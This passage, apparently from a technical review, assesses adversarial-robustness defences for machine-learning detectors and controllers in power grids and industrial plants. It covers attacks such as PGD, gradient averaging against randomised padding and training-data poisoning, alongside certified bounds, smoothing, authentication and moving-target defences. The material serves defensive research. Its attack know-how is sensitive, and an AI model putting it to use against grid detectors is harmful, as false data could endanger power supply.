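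Detection rose sharply with the first one or two zeros, then more slowly. Accuracy on unperturbed data settled at about 96%. The results didn't follow the simple formula exactly, because some perturbations worked in more than one position.

An adaptive attacker could look for such perturbations by computing the gradient for all five positions and following the average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use several paddings and argue that this would take more effort and weaken the attack, but they did not test it. Athalye and colleagues had already used averaged gradients to break a random resizing and padding defence for images, one of the methods that inspired this one. The comparison with adversarial training is uneven because the adversarially trained model was attacked on its actual inputs, while the attack on the padded model ignored most of the possible positions.

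Later work has not closed this gap. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) extended padding to four test grids with 14 to 300 buses, using several random paddings of each record. Its attacks used random noise, a single noise pattern for many records, or repeated Gaussian noise. None of them used the detector's gradients or took the padding into account. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) proposes another lightweight padding defence against false data in power grids. Padding changes only the detector's input, whereas moving-target defence changes the grid's electrical settings.

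### An estimator that trains only on clean data

A neural network can also replace the estimator itself. Falas and colleagues trained one on 14,822 clean snapshots of a 118-bus grid and tested it on false data. The network takes readings of the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus and outputs estimated voltage magnitudes and angles, along with cleaned-up power readings.

The training loss has four parts. Two measure errors in voltage magnitude and angle. The other two measure how much the cleaned-up active and reactive power differ from the values calculated from the estimated voltages using the power-flow equations. Reactive power is the part that moves back and forth without doing useful work.

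Balancing these parts by hand is difficult because their sizes change during training. Falas and colleagues give each part Lₘ a learned number sₘ and minimise the sum of

½ · e^(−2sₘ) · Lₘ + sₘ.

For a fixed Lₘ, this is smallest when e^(−2sₘ) = 1/Lₘ, so a part with a large error gets a small weight and doesn't dominate the others. The method limits the range of sₘ and adds a penalty when the combined weight of the two physics parts falls below that of the voltage parts.

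The basic form of the test attack pushed the false state as far from the true one as the grid's limits allowed. The stricter form also kept the mismatch at each bus close to its original pattern. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over voltage magnitudes and angles in three attacked zones.

| Estimator | Basic attack | Stricter attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weights learned during training | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
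| Fixed weights | 0.0064 | 0.0176 |
| Final learned weights, fixed from the start | 0.0117 | 0.0264 |
| Earlier physics-informed network, retrained | 0.0140 | 0.0451 |

Learned weights cut the error by 55% relative to fixed weights across both attacks. Starting with the final weights gave worse results (third row), which shows that adjusting the weights during training matters.

None of the four estimators in *Learning Without Adversarial Training* used adversarial training, so the result doesn't show whether the paper's method is better than it. The tables cover only attacked snapshots, so part of the 55% could come from better accuracy in general rather than greater resistance to attack.

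The attacks maximised the change in the grid's reported state without using the network's gradients, so they were weaker than a white-box attack on the network would be. Other false readings within the same limits might cause larger errors. A fair comparison would train the same network on perturbed power readings and attack each version using its gradients. It should also include real changes in demand of similar size, because an estimator that is insensitive to all unusual readings could miss them.

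### Surges in household consumption

Utilities can also look for attacks in consumption data. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri (2025) consider an attacker who hijacks internet-connected heaters, air conditioners and car chargers and switches them on together to destabilise the grid. The meters accurately record the abnormal consumption. The attacker knows nothing about the detector and does not try to compute a perturbation against it.

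The detector predicts a household's next reading from the previous 60. It raises an alarm when the prediction error is large compared with the average error so far. An ordinary forecaster can miss a long surge because its predictions soon rise to match the new readings. When the surge ends, the predictions stay too high for a while and cause false alarms.

To prevent this, Madabhushi and Dewri altered 5% of the training records. They changed only the last of the 60 readings, by 4 to 13 kilowatts, and kept the true next reading as the target. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD but reversed the sign of the gradient step, so the perturbations were meant to lower the loss. Adversarial training normally uses perturbations that raise it.

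The steps are so large that they may often raise the loss anyway. Suppose the last reading is 1.0 kilowatt, the forecast is 1.0 and the true next reading is 1.2. A small increase in the last reading would improve the forecast, so a one-step search adds, say, 8 kilowatts. A model that follows its latest input closely would then overshoot by several kilowatts. Random changes of the same size should have a similar effect, and for the simplest network they worked about as well as the gradient methods.

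The table shows results on the main dataset, which comes from one household. A shift attack adds a constant amount of power, while a ramp attack builds up gradually.

| Network | Training | Shift: detected | Shift: false alarms | Ramp: detected | Ramp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Ordinary | 55.3% | 48.4% | 51.5% | 49.2% |
| | FGSM | 98.6% | 5.0% | 79.6% | 5.5% |
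| | PGD | 98.6% | 4.6% | 81.4% | 5.0% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51.4% | 44.1% | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| | FGSM | 95.1% | 12.2% | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| | BIM | 45.2% | 18.7% | 44.0% | 20.4% |
| | PGD | 55.7% | 38.7% | 52.4% | 33.0% |
| Convolutional LSTM | Ordinary | 96.4% | 5.9% | 79.8% | 7.9% |
| | PGD | 96.3% | 5.3% | 81.0% | 7.5% |

The simplest network improved most and caught up with the convolutional LSTM, which gained almost nothing. Results on a Mexican and a Norwegian household were similar.

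Many of the test attacks were easy to spot, however. The surges ranged from 1 to 100 kilowatts, so a fixed rule that flags any reading above 20 kilowatts would catch the shift attacks in 80% of the test profiles. Surges below 20 kilowatts that affected more than 70% of readings were a harder test and gave better evidence that the method helps. On these, FGSM-style training raised the perceptron's detection rate from 28% to 89% and cut false alarms from 85% to 3%.

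False alarms could still make the detector impractical. At one reading a minute, a 4.6% rate means about 66 a day from one household. Training also kept the perceptron's and LSTM's predictions below 5 kilowatts, so a customer who starts charging a car at 7 kilowatts may look like an attack. Madabhushi and Dewri acknowledge that genuine surges could trigger false alarms. An attacker who knew how the detector worked might also choose smaller or slower increases, which would probably be harder to catch, based on the ramp tests.

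### Predicting whether voltage will recover

After a short circuit, voltages may recover within seconds or collapse. In *QSTAformer*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which will happen on a simulated 39-bus grid. Their model is a transformer, a network that learns which parts of a sequence to combine. It includes a small quantum circuit, which they simulated on an ordinary computer.

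PGD and a momentum version of iterative FGSM perturbed the voltage readings by up to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 of the nominal value. A third attack, Carlini–Wagner, measured the size of the perturbation by its ℓ2 norm. The tests included both white-box and grey-box settings. In the grey-box tests, the attacker knew only details such as the type of input and the output probabilities.

Before adversarial training, the model's accuracy fell steeply as the attacks grew stronger. It levelled off at around 20% under the grey-box Carlini–Wagner attack, and the model failed completely under the strongest PGD and momentum attacks. After adversarial training, the model was 99.91% accurate on clean data and 95.43% accurate on average under the three attacks.

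That 95.43% probably overestimates robust accuracy. Li, Ma and colleagues describe generating the adversarial examples and mixing them with clean records before splitting the mixture into training and test sets. If the reported test used those examples, it measured resistance to attacks made against an earlier model. A random split could also put perturbed copies of the same event in both sets.

The labels add further uncertainty. Of the 2,040 original simulations, 1,150 had no clear outcome, so a clustering algorithm assigned their labels. A generative network then helped expand the data to 10,000 records. Without these two steps, the same model was 63.89% accurate on clean data and 54.17% under attack, so much of the final score comes from the labelling and expansion. A fresh attack on the finished model, using only simulations with clear outcomes, would be a much stronger test.

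### From one prediction to a series of actions

Because a controller's actions change its later inputs, an attack may do most of its harm hours afterwards. For example, false readings could make a controller discharge a battery at noon, which may do little harm at the time but leave the battery empty in the evening, when demand peaks and voltages fall. A search for attacks that considers only their immediate effect would miss this one.

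Adversarial training for controllers therefore uses the total reward over an episode of T steps. At step t, the controller receives the perturbed readings sₜ + δₜ and chooses an action. The grid responds to that action from its true state sₜ, and the controller earns a reward rₜ. Training looks for the parameters θ that solve

max over θ of [ min over δ₁, …, δ_T in Δ of the expected sum of r₁, …, r_T ].

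Max and min are in the opposite order from a classifier's objective because training maximizes a controller's reward but minimizes a classifier's loss.

#### Opponents that disconnect power lines

An early version of this idea for grids used physical attacks instead of false readings. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), Omnes, Marot and Donnot of the French grid operator RTE trained a controller to keep a simulated grid running while an opponent disconnected lines. They wanted the controller to satisfy the "N-1" rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single component.

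Their equations describe a controller and an opponent that are each optimal against the other. In practice, they used a fixed opponent that disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, once a day. It chose lines at random but favoured those carrying unusually heavy loads.

Omnes and colleagues compared controllers from two public competitions, one without an opponent and one with. A leading controller from the competition without an opponent scored 58.2 there and 19.1 in the other. Three controllers from the competition with an opponent scored 64 to 74 without the opponent and 45 to 61 with it. This suggests that adversarial training helped, but different teams built the controllers with different methods. Omnes and colleagues also acknowledge that one strong controller from the competition without an opponent is too few for a firm conclusion. In a separate test of how well each controller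 prepared for the loss of a line, only one of the three clearly beat a simple program that reconnects lines.

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) replaced the fixed rule with an opponent that learned which lines to disconnect. Even random disconnections cut one prize-winning controller's average run on a 118-bus grid from 738 steps to 55. The learned attacks reduced the performance of winning controllers by more than 90%.

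Pan and colleagues then continued training one controller against the learned opponent and reported better results with and without attacks. The opponent stopped learning before this training began, so it could not exploit new weaknesses in the improved controller. One-off augmentation has the same limitation for classifiers. Pan and colleagues chose the simpler approach of a fixed opponent because earlier research had found that training both sides in turn was slow and did not reliably improve robustness.

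#### False readings in voltage control

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) studied perturbations to a controller's inputs. They simulated a 123-bus distribution network with 20 solar installations. The controller sets inverters, batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators once an hour for 24 hours. Its reward falls when voltages go outside their limits, power losses rise or equipment switches too often.

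The controller estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects after taking action a in state s. The attacker uses PGD to find voltage readings that push the controller towards the action with the lowest Q. By using Q instead of the immediate reward, the attacker takes some account of later harm, although Q is only an estimate.

The attack could change each voltage reading by up to δ = 0.1, where 1 is the nominal voltage. That is a large change, because the safe range is only 0.95 to 1.05. PGD took 20 steps of 0.0125 from a random start, enough to cross the whole perturbation set.

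During ordinary training, the controller adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. After the first 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, Chung and Zhang replaced s′ with a perturbed version about half the time. This update treats the false readings as the grid's real condition. A closer match to the min-max objective would choose the next action from the false readings but calculate its value in the true state.

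They trained one controller without attacks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and tested each for 50 episodes. Each violation in the table is one instance of a bus voltage outside the safe range. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Training | Clean reward | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
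| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 | 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 | 0 |

Without an attack, the ordinary controller had 650 violations, so PGD increased them more than eightfold. The PGD-trained controller had none under either attack, and its clean reward was slightly better than the ordinary controller's. The FGSM-trained controller had no violations under FGSM but 257 under PGD.

The ordinary controller is a weak baseline, though. It broke the voltage limits about once every two hours even without an attacker, and Chung and Zhang report that it learned more slowly than the others. Perturbed training may have produced a better controller overall, perhaps by exposing it to more varied conditions. Comparing the PGD-trained controller with an ordinary one that keeps voltages within limits on clean data would show how much of the improvement is specific to attacks.

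The test was also small, with 50 episodes based on variations of only three daily load profiles. Even if the episodes had been independent, seeing no violations would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6% of days. The comparison also omits the spread across repeated training runs.

The PGD attack used the same budget, number of steps and target in training and testing, so the results don't show how the controller would perform against larger perturbations, more restarts or an attacker who plans several hours ahead. FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused more violations. A search that directly maximised violations over the whole day might find failures that both attacks missed.

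## What adversarial training does not guarantee, and what can be added

Adversarial training relies on a search that can miss the worst perturbation. If the search finds a perturbation δ̂ in the set Δ, then

L(f_θ(x + δ̂), y) ≤ max over δ in Δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≤ U(x),

where U(x) is any number that the true maximum provably cannot exceed. An attack gives only the left-hand side, a lower bound on the worst loss. A guarantee needs an upper bound U(x) below 0.693, the smallest cross-entropy that a wrong answer can have.

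### Interval bounds

The simplest way to compute U(x) is interval bound propagation. It gives each input a range, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the lowest and highest values that each unit in the next layer can take. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every output score. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the prediction cannot change.

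The ranges are often too wide because the method treats units as if they varied independently. Suppose a sensor reading lies between 0.3 and 0.7, two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both copy it, and the score is 3h₁ − 2h₂, where a positive score gives the correct label. The two units are always equal, so the score never falls below 0.3 and the model gives the correct label for every reading in the range. The interval method cannot prove this, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ and gets 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.5. The true worst loss is 0.554, but the method's upper bound is 0.974.

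Verifiers close such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. For readings from 0.3 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 0.7, the interval method gives lowest scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, which completes the proof. In large networks, verifiers usually split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off, so the number of cases can double with every unit.

Certified training makes proofs easier by lowering the upper bound during training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines both bounds in a method called AD-CERT. One part of the loss trains a network so that its predictions on perturbed inputs match those of an adversarially trained "teacher" on clean inputs. The other part is the interval bound. The table compares models on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model classifies correctly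 with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

| ε | Model | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 88.7 | 72.4 | about 0 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| 8/255 | Adversarially trained teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| | Interval bounds alone | 48.5 | – | 35.3 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | SortNet, a specialised architecture | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |

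The zeros mean that the verifier proved nothing about the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, so they are not evidence that the teachers are weak. At 8/255, the teacher's true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere below 42%, while AD-CERT's must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%. This greater certainty comes with a loss of about 20 points of clean accuracy.

The difference is wider for larger adversarially trained networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench rankings that Bunzel examined keeps 75.3% accuracy under attack at 8/255, almost twice the best certified accuracy at that perturbation size. A plant that chose a certified detector today would probably have to accept many more false alarms.

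### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

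Here p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common label, p_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two labels, p_B can be set to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ = 0.25 and a detector labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "attack". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.32. On a SWaT state with 51 values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could then change one reading by almost 0.32, or every reading by almost 0.045, and the detector would still label the state "attack". If the detector reads 60 such states at once and the attacker changes all 3,060 values equally, the guarantee covers a change of only about 0.006 in each.

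The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, which limits the radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises the largest possible radius only to 0.95. The relay detectors that Saber and colleagues tested take about a millisecond per record, so running 1,000 copies one after another would take about a second, but a relay has only about 30 milliseconds.

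Noise also harms performance on clean data. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a level sensor spanning 1,000 millimetres has a standard deviation of 250 millimetres, enough to hide many real faults. Independent noise on each channel also makes the readings violate the balance equations, so a detector that relies on those equations may lose its best evidence.

### Guarantees for power-system models

Engineers have proved properties of several grid models, mostly small ones. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, studied classifiers that predict whether a grid is safe at a given operating point, including after it loses a component. They gave every ReLU unit an on/off variable and used an optimisation solver to search all combinations.

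For a 9-bus grid, finding the smallest perturbation that changed the neural network's answer took 5.5 seconds on average. Setting 80% of the network's weights to zero reduced that to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. For a 162-bus grid, the solver could not prove the tested property within 50 minutes on the full neural network, but took 22 seconds on the sparse one.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also checked the true label of every perturbed input. Many of the larger perturbations had moved the grid from a safe condition to an unsafe one, so the classifier was right to change its output. They then retrained the 9-bus classifier on 1,152 perturbed inputs it had misclassified. Clean accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, and the share of test points with a genuine adversarial example within 10% fell from 2.9% to 0.9%. They generated the examples only once but searched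 again for attacks on the retrained network, so their evidence is stronger than that of most one-off augmentation studies.

Later verifiers use faster bounds. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) describes a procedure for verifying a network that predicts whether a grid will stay stable after a disturbance. It first attacks the network, then tries a fast bound and, if necessary, a tighter one. The result is "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown".

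Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) scaled verification up to 793 buses in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Their neural networks plan the cheapest generation that meets demand within the grid's limits. Some were trained with a penalty on the proved worst violation of those limits. The table shows violations for the neural network that predicts every voltage in the 793-bus grid. Values are per-unit, so 1 equals the nominal voltage or the grid's reference power.

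| Limit | Training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| | With bound penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Bus voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| | With bound penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst violation lies between the last two columns. The penalty greatly narrowed that range, but the largest violations in the tests did not fall, so some of the gain may come from easier proofs rather than safer behaviour. A bound of 0.35 on voltage is still far too loose for a grid whose safe range is 0.95 to 1.05. Training took 1.42 times as long with the penalty.

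These proofs cover every demand between 60% and 100% of nominal. They do not protect against a false demand reading inside that range, because a plan can meet every limit for the reported demand and still be wrong for the actual demand.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) tests a verification tool on three types of graph neural network that predict voltages on a 24-bus grid. The paper uses only ten cases for each type and describes the test as a demonstration of feasibility. The tool cannot yet handle attention, the main component of transformers, so it could not check a voltage-stability model like QSTAformer.

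For networks too large for exact proofs, NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee based on sampling. With 9,230 samples, it gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from a chosen distribution produce outputs within a computed range. This guarantee suits random variation better than attacks, because an attacker does not draw inputs at random and may look for the 0.1% that it leaves out.

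### Perturbations and conditions outside the training set

Adversarial training and certificates both depend on the chosen perturbation set. Training against one norm can leave a model weak against another, and a certificate for ε = 0.05 does not cover a change of 0.06. This matters most where an attacker can send any value, as with the remote current at a differential relay. A small perturbation budget does not describe that attacker, so the defence has to rely on physical limits and on readings the attacker cannot alter.

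Normal changes in the grid can also make a model's training out of date. In the earlier three-bus triangle, the flows were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.52, and the third always equalled the sum of the other two. If an operator opens the third line while supply and demand stay the same, the flows become 0.83, 0.73 and 0. These readings are genuine, but the third now differs from the sum of the other two by 1.56. A detector trained on the old relation would raise an alarm, and a search that enforced it would generate impossible attacks.

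A defender can include common line outages and seasons in the training data, with the correct equations for each. After any other change to the network, the sensors or the usual demand, the model needs to be tested again on clean and perturbed data.

### Corrupted training data

Adversarial training assumes that the labels are correct. If an attacker inserts a record of an attack into the training data labelled normal, the search will perturb that record and the model will learn to classify all the records around it as normal too. Adversarial training could therefore make this kind of corruption worse.

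When NIST released an earlier edition of its taxonomy of attacks, co-author Alina Oprea said that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough for a poisoning attack.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, from August 2026, compares eleven SWaT detectors that learn only from normal data. The researchers corrupted the training data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, and adding noise to normal readings. The corruption ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. The table shows each detector's F1 score and share of missed attacks after clean training, and the largest drop in F1 under any corruption.

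| Detector | Basis for an alarm | Clean F1 | Missed | Largest F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
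| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal components (PCA) | Departure from the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Rare values on single channels | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Easy separation by random splits | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
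| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed average | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors that were most accurate on clean data also lost the most accuracy when attack readings were mixed into the training data. Adding random attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to about 0.335, and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. A nearest-neighbour detector needs only five similar training readings to accept an attack as normal. PCA is less affected because it summarises all the data in a few broad patterns, which a small number of bad records barely changes.

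These drops are this large partly because the detectors were trained on near-copies of the test attacks labelled as normal. One per cent is about 2,800 attack readings, drawn from the same attacks as the test readings. An intruder who added records of only one attack would probably lower the overall score less, but could still hide that attack.

Noise did little harm, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each channel's own. The researchers also set every alarm threshold on clean, labelled data, which a plant with corrupted logs might not have. None of the three methods optimised the corruption against a particular detector, so a skilled attacker could do more damage to the detectors that remained stable.

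The results support protecting a plant's logs first, by restricting write access and keeping a separate copy that nobody can alter. Engineers can also train a PCA detector on the same data, which took 1.5 seconds in these tests, and investigate when its results differ from the main detector's.

### Authenticating the measurements

Authentication reveals whether an intruder has changed readings on their way to the detector. The sending device uses a secret key to compute a short code from the reading and its time, and the receiver uses the same key to check the code. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for a false reading, even one that would fool the model. Including the time also exposes old readings that an attacker replays.

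This protects against attacks on a communication link better than adversarial training does. It would block the false remote currents that Saber and colleagues studied, unless the intruder controlled the relay at the far end. It does not help if the attacker has taken over a device that holds the key, tampers with the sensor, or disturbs the clocks that two relays use to align their current measurements. Older equipment may lack the computing power it needs or a safe place to store keys.

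### Physical consistency checks

Checks based on physical laws stop perturbations that ignore those laws. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written by a task force of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, compares FGSM attacks on an image classifier and on a false-data detector. Small perturbations fooled the image classifier, but the bad-data test caught perturbations to the grid data before they were large enough to fool the detector often.

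A search that includes the physical equations can get past both. According to the task force, modified Carlini–Wagner attacks do this, but perturbations that evade detection more often also tend to change the original false data more, which weakens its effect on the grid. Physical checks therefore reduce the harm an attacker can do unnoticed, even when they do not stop the attack. They work best when they use readings from separate equipment, since an attacker who controls every reading in an equation can always keep it balanced.

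### Reconstructing the input

Another protection passes each input through an autoencoder meant to remove the perturbation before classification. In *ADVIS-G*, Acharya, Al Sardy and colleagues (2026) built one for a detector of malicious network traffic in smart grids. The detector converts each communication session into an image. They attacked the detector with a momentum version of iterative FGSM at a perturbation rate of 0.1.

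| Defence | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| None, no attack | above 0.96 |
| None, under attack | 0.5 |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 0.7 |
| U-Net autoencoder, under attack | 0.90 |
| RDU-Net autoencoder, under attack | 0.92 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes. The U-Net did better than the RDU-Net on normal images and under heavier attacks. Combining an autoencoder with adversarial training gave the best results under stronger attacks.

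The size of the reconstruction error can also reveal an attack. With the RDU-Net, this test had an area under the curve of 0.914, meaning that a perturbed input had a larger error than a clean one in about 91% of random pairs. With the U-Net, the area was 0.865. Neither test is accurate enough to trigger an alarm on its own in a system that makes tens of thousands of decisions a day.

If the attacks targeted only the classifier, the autoencoder's better results would be weak evidence that it defends better than adversarial training, because an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute gradients through both networks. In a plant, an autoencoder trained on normal readings may also remove the signs of a real fault when it reconstructs the data.

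### Moving-target defence

Moving-target defence regularly changes the system so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. In a power grid, operators can use power electronics to change the reactance of some lines, which determines how much power flows through each.

Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry a flow equal to the angle difference x between their ends. An attacker who adds 0.1 to both flow readings shifts the estimate of x by 0.1 and leaves no residual. The operator then raises the second line's reactance by 25%, so that it carries only 0.8x. The same false data now shifts the estimate by 0.11 and leaves residuals of −0.010 and 0.012. The operator could detect these residuals if the meters were precise, but noise of 0.01 would hide them. An attacker who learned the new setting could add 0.1 and 0.08 instead and again leave no residual.

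Larger changes in reactance expose more attacks but push power away from its cheapest routes. The task force describes a combined defence that needs only small changes. This defence also uses a majority vote among several detectors with different decision boundaries, since a perturbation made for one detector often fails to fool another.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) changes the labels on the data instead of changing the grid. A device that collects readings from many sensors shuffles the sensors' identities before sending the data to the control centre. The control centre reverses the shuffle using a shared secret number, the seed, or by matching readings to predicted values. An attacker who alters the data in transit changes the wrong sensors' readings, so the false readings no longer agree with one another. A learned controller decides how many identities to shuffle and how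 to recover them.

In simulations of grids with 14, 57 and 118 buses, fewer than 3% of attacks stayed hidden, and the bad-data check detected more than 93% of the altered readings. On test hardware, a shuffle took less than 18 milliseconds on average.

The method depends heavily on keeping its seed secret. On the 14-bus grid, when an attacker had the seed and the system relied on it completely, detection fell to 8.45% even with every identity shuffled. When few identities were shuffled, more attacks got through with a stolen seed than with no defence. Haider and colleagues send the seed over an authenticated, encrypted channel. A utility with such a channel should first consider using it to authenticate the readings themselves. Shuffling also cannot displace false data injected before the readings reach the collecting device.

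### Do fixed defences always fail?

The task force argues that a fixed defence will eventually fail against an adaptive attacker, and that only one that keeps changing can offer long-term protection. Grids run continuously for years, so an intruder has time to probe the detector, learn how it behaves and design a perturbation that evades it. On this view, adversarial training mostly protects against attacks that resemble those used in training.

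An adversarially trained model still fails on many perturbed inputs, and a patient attacker can look for them. But not every fixed defence collapses. PGD training kept most of its measured accuracy when Athalye and colleagues re-tested it with stronger attacks, and a correct certificate holds within its perturbation set however long the attacker studies the model.

Defences that change over time can also fail. An attacker can defeat a randomised defence by averaging gradients, and could search for one perturbation that fools most of a pool of detectors. Each added layer therefore needs testing as part of the complete system, against an adaptive attacker who knows how the system changes but not its current secret.

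Haider and colleagues ran a test of this kind, using an attacker that learned by trial and error and had information on how many identities the defence shuffled and how it recovered them. Fewer than 2.6% of its attacks stayed hidden, and detection stayed above 92%. This is better evidence than most studies of added layers provide. Still, the learned attacker did no better than the limit reported for the fixed attacks, so it may not have found the defence's real weaknesses.

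NIST is more cautious than the task force. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues group adversarial training with randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion. They warn that all three trade some accuracy for robustness and need extra computation. The taxonomy covers machine learning in general, so a utility has to work out for itself which perturbations are physically possible and how many false alarms its operators can handle.
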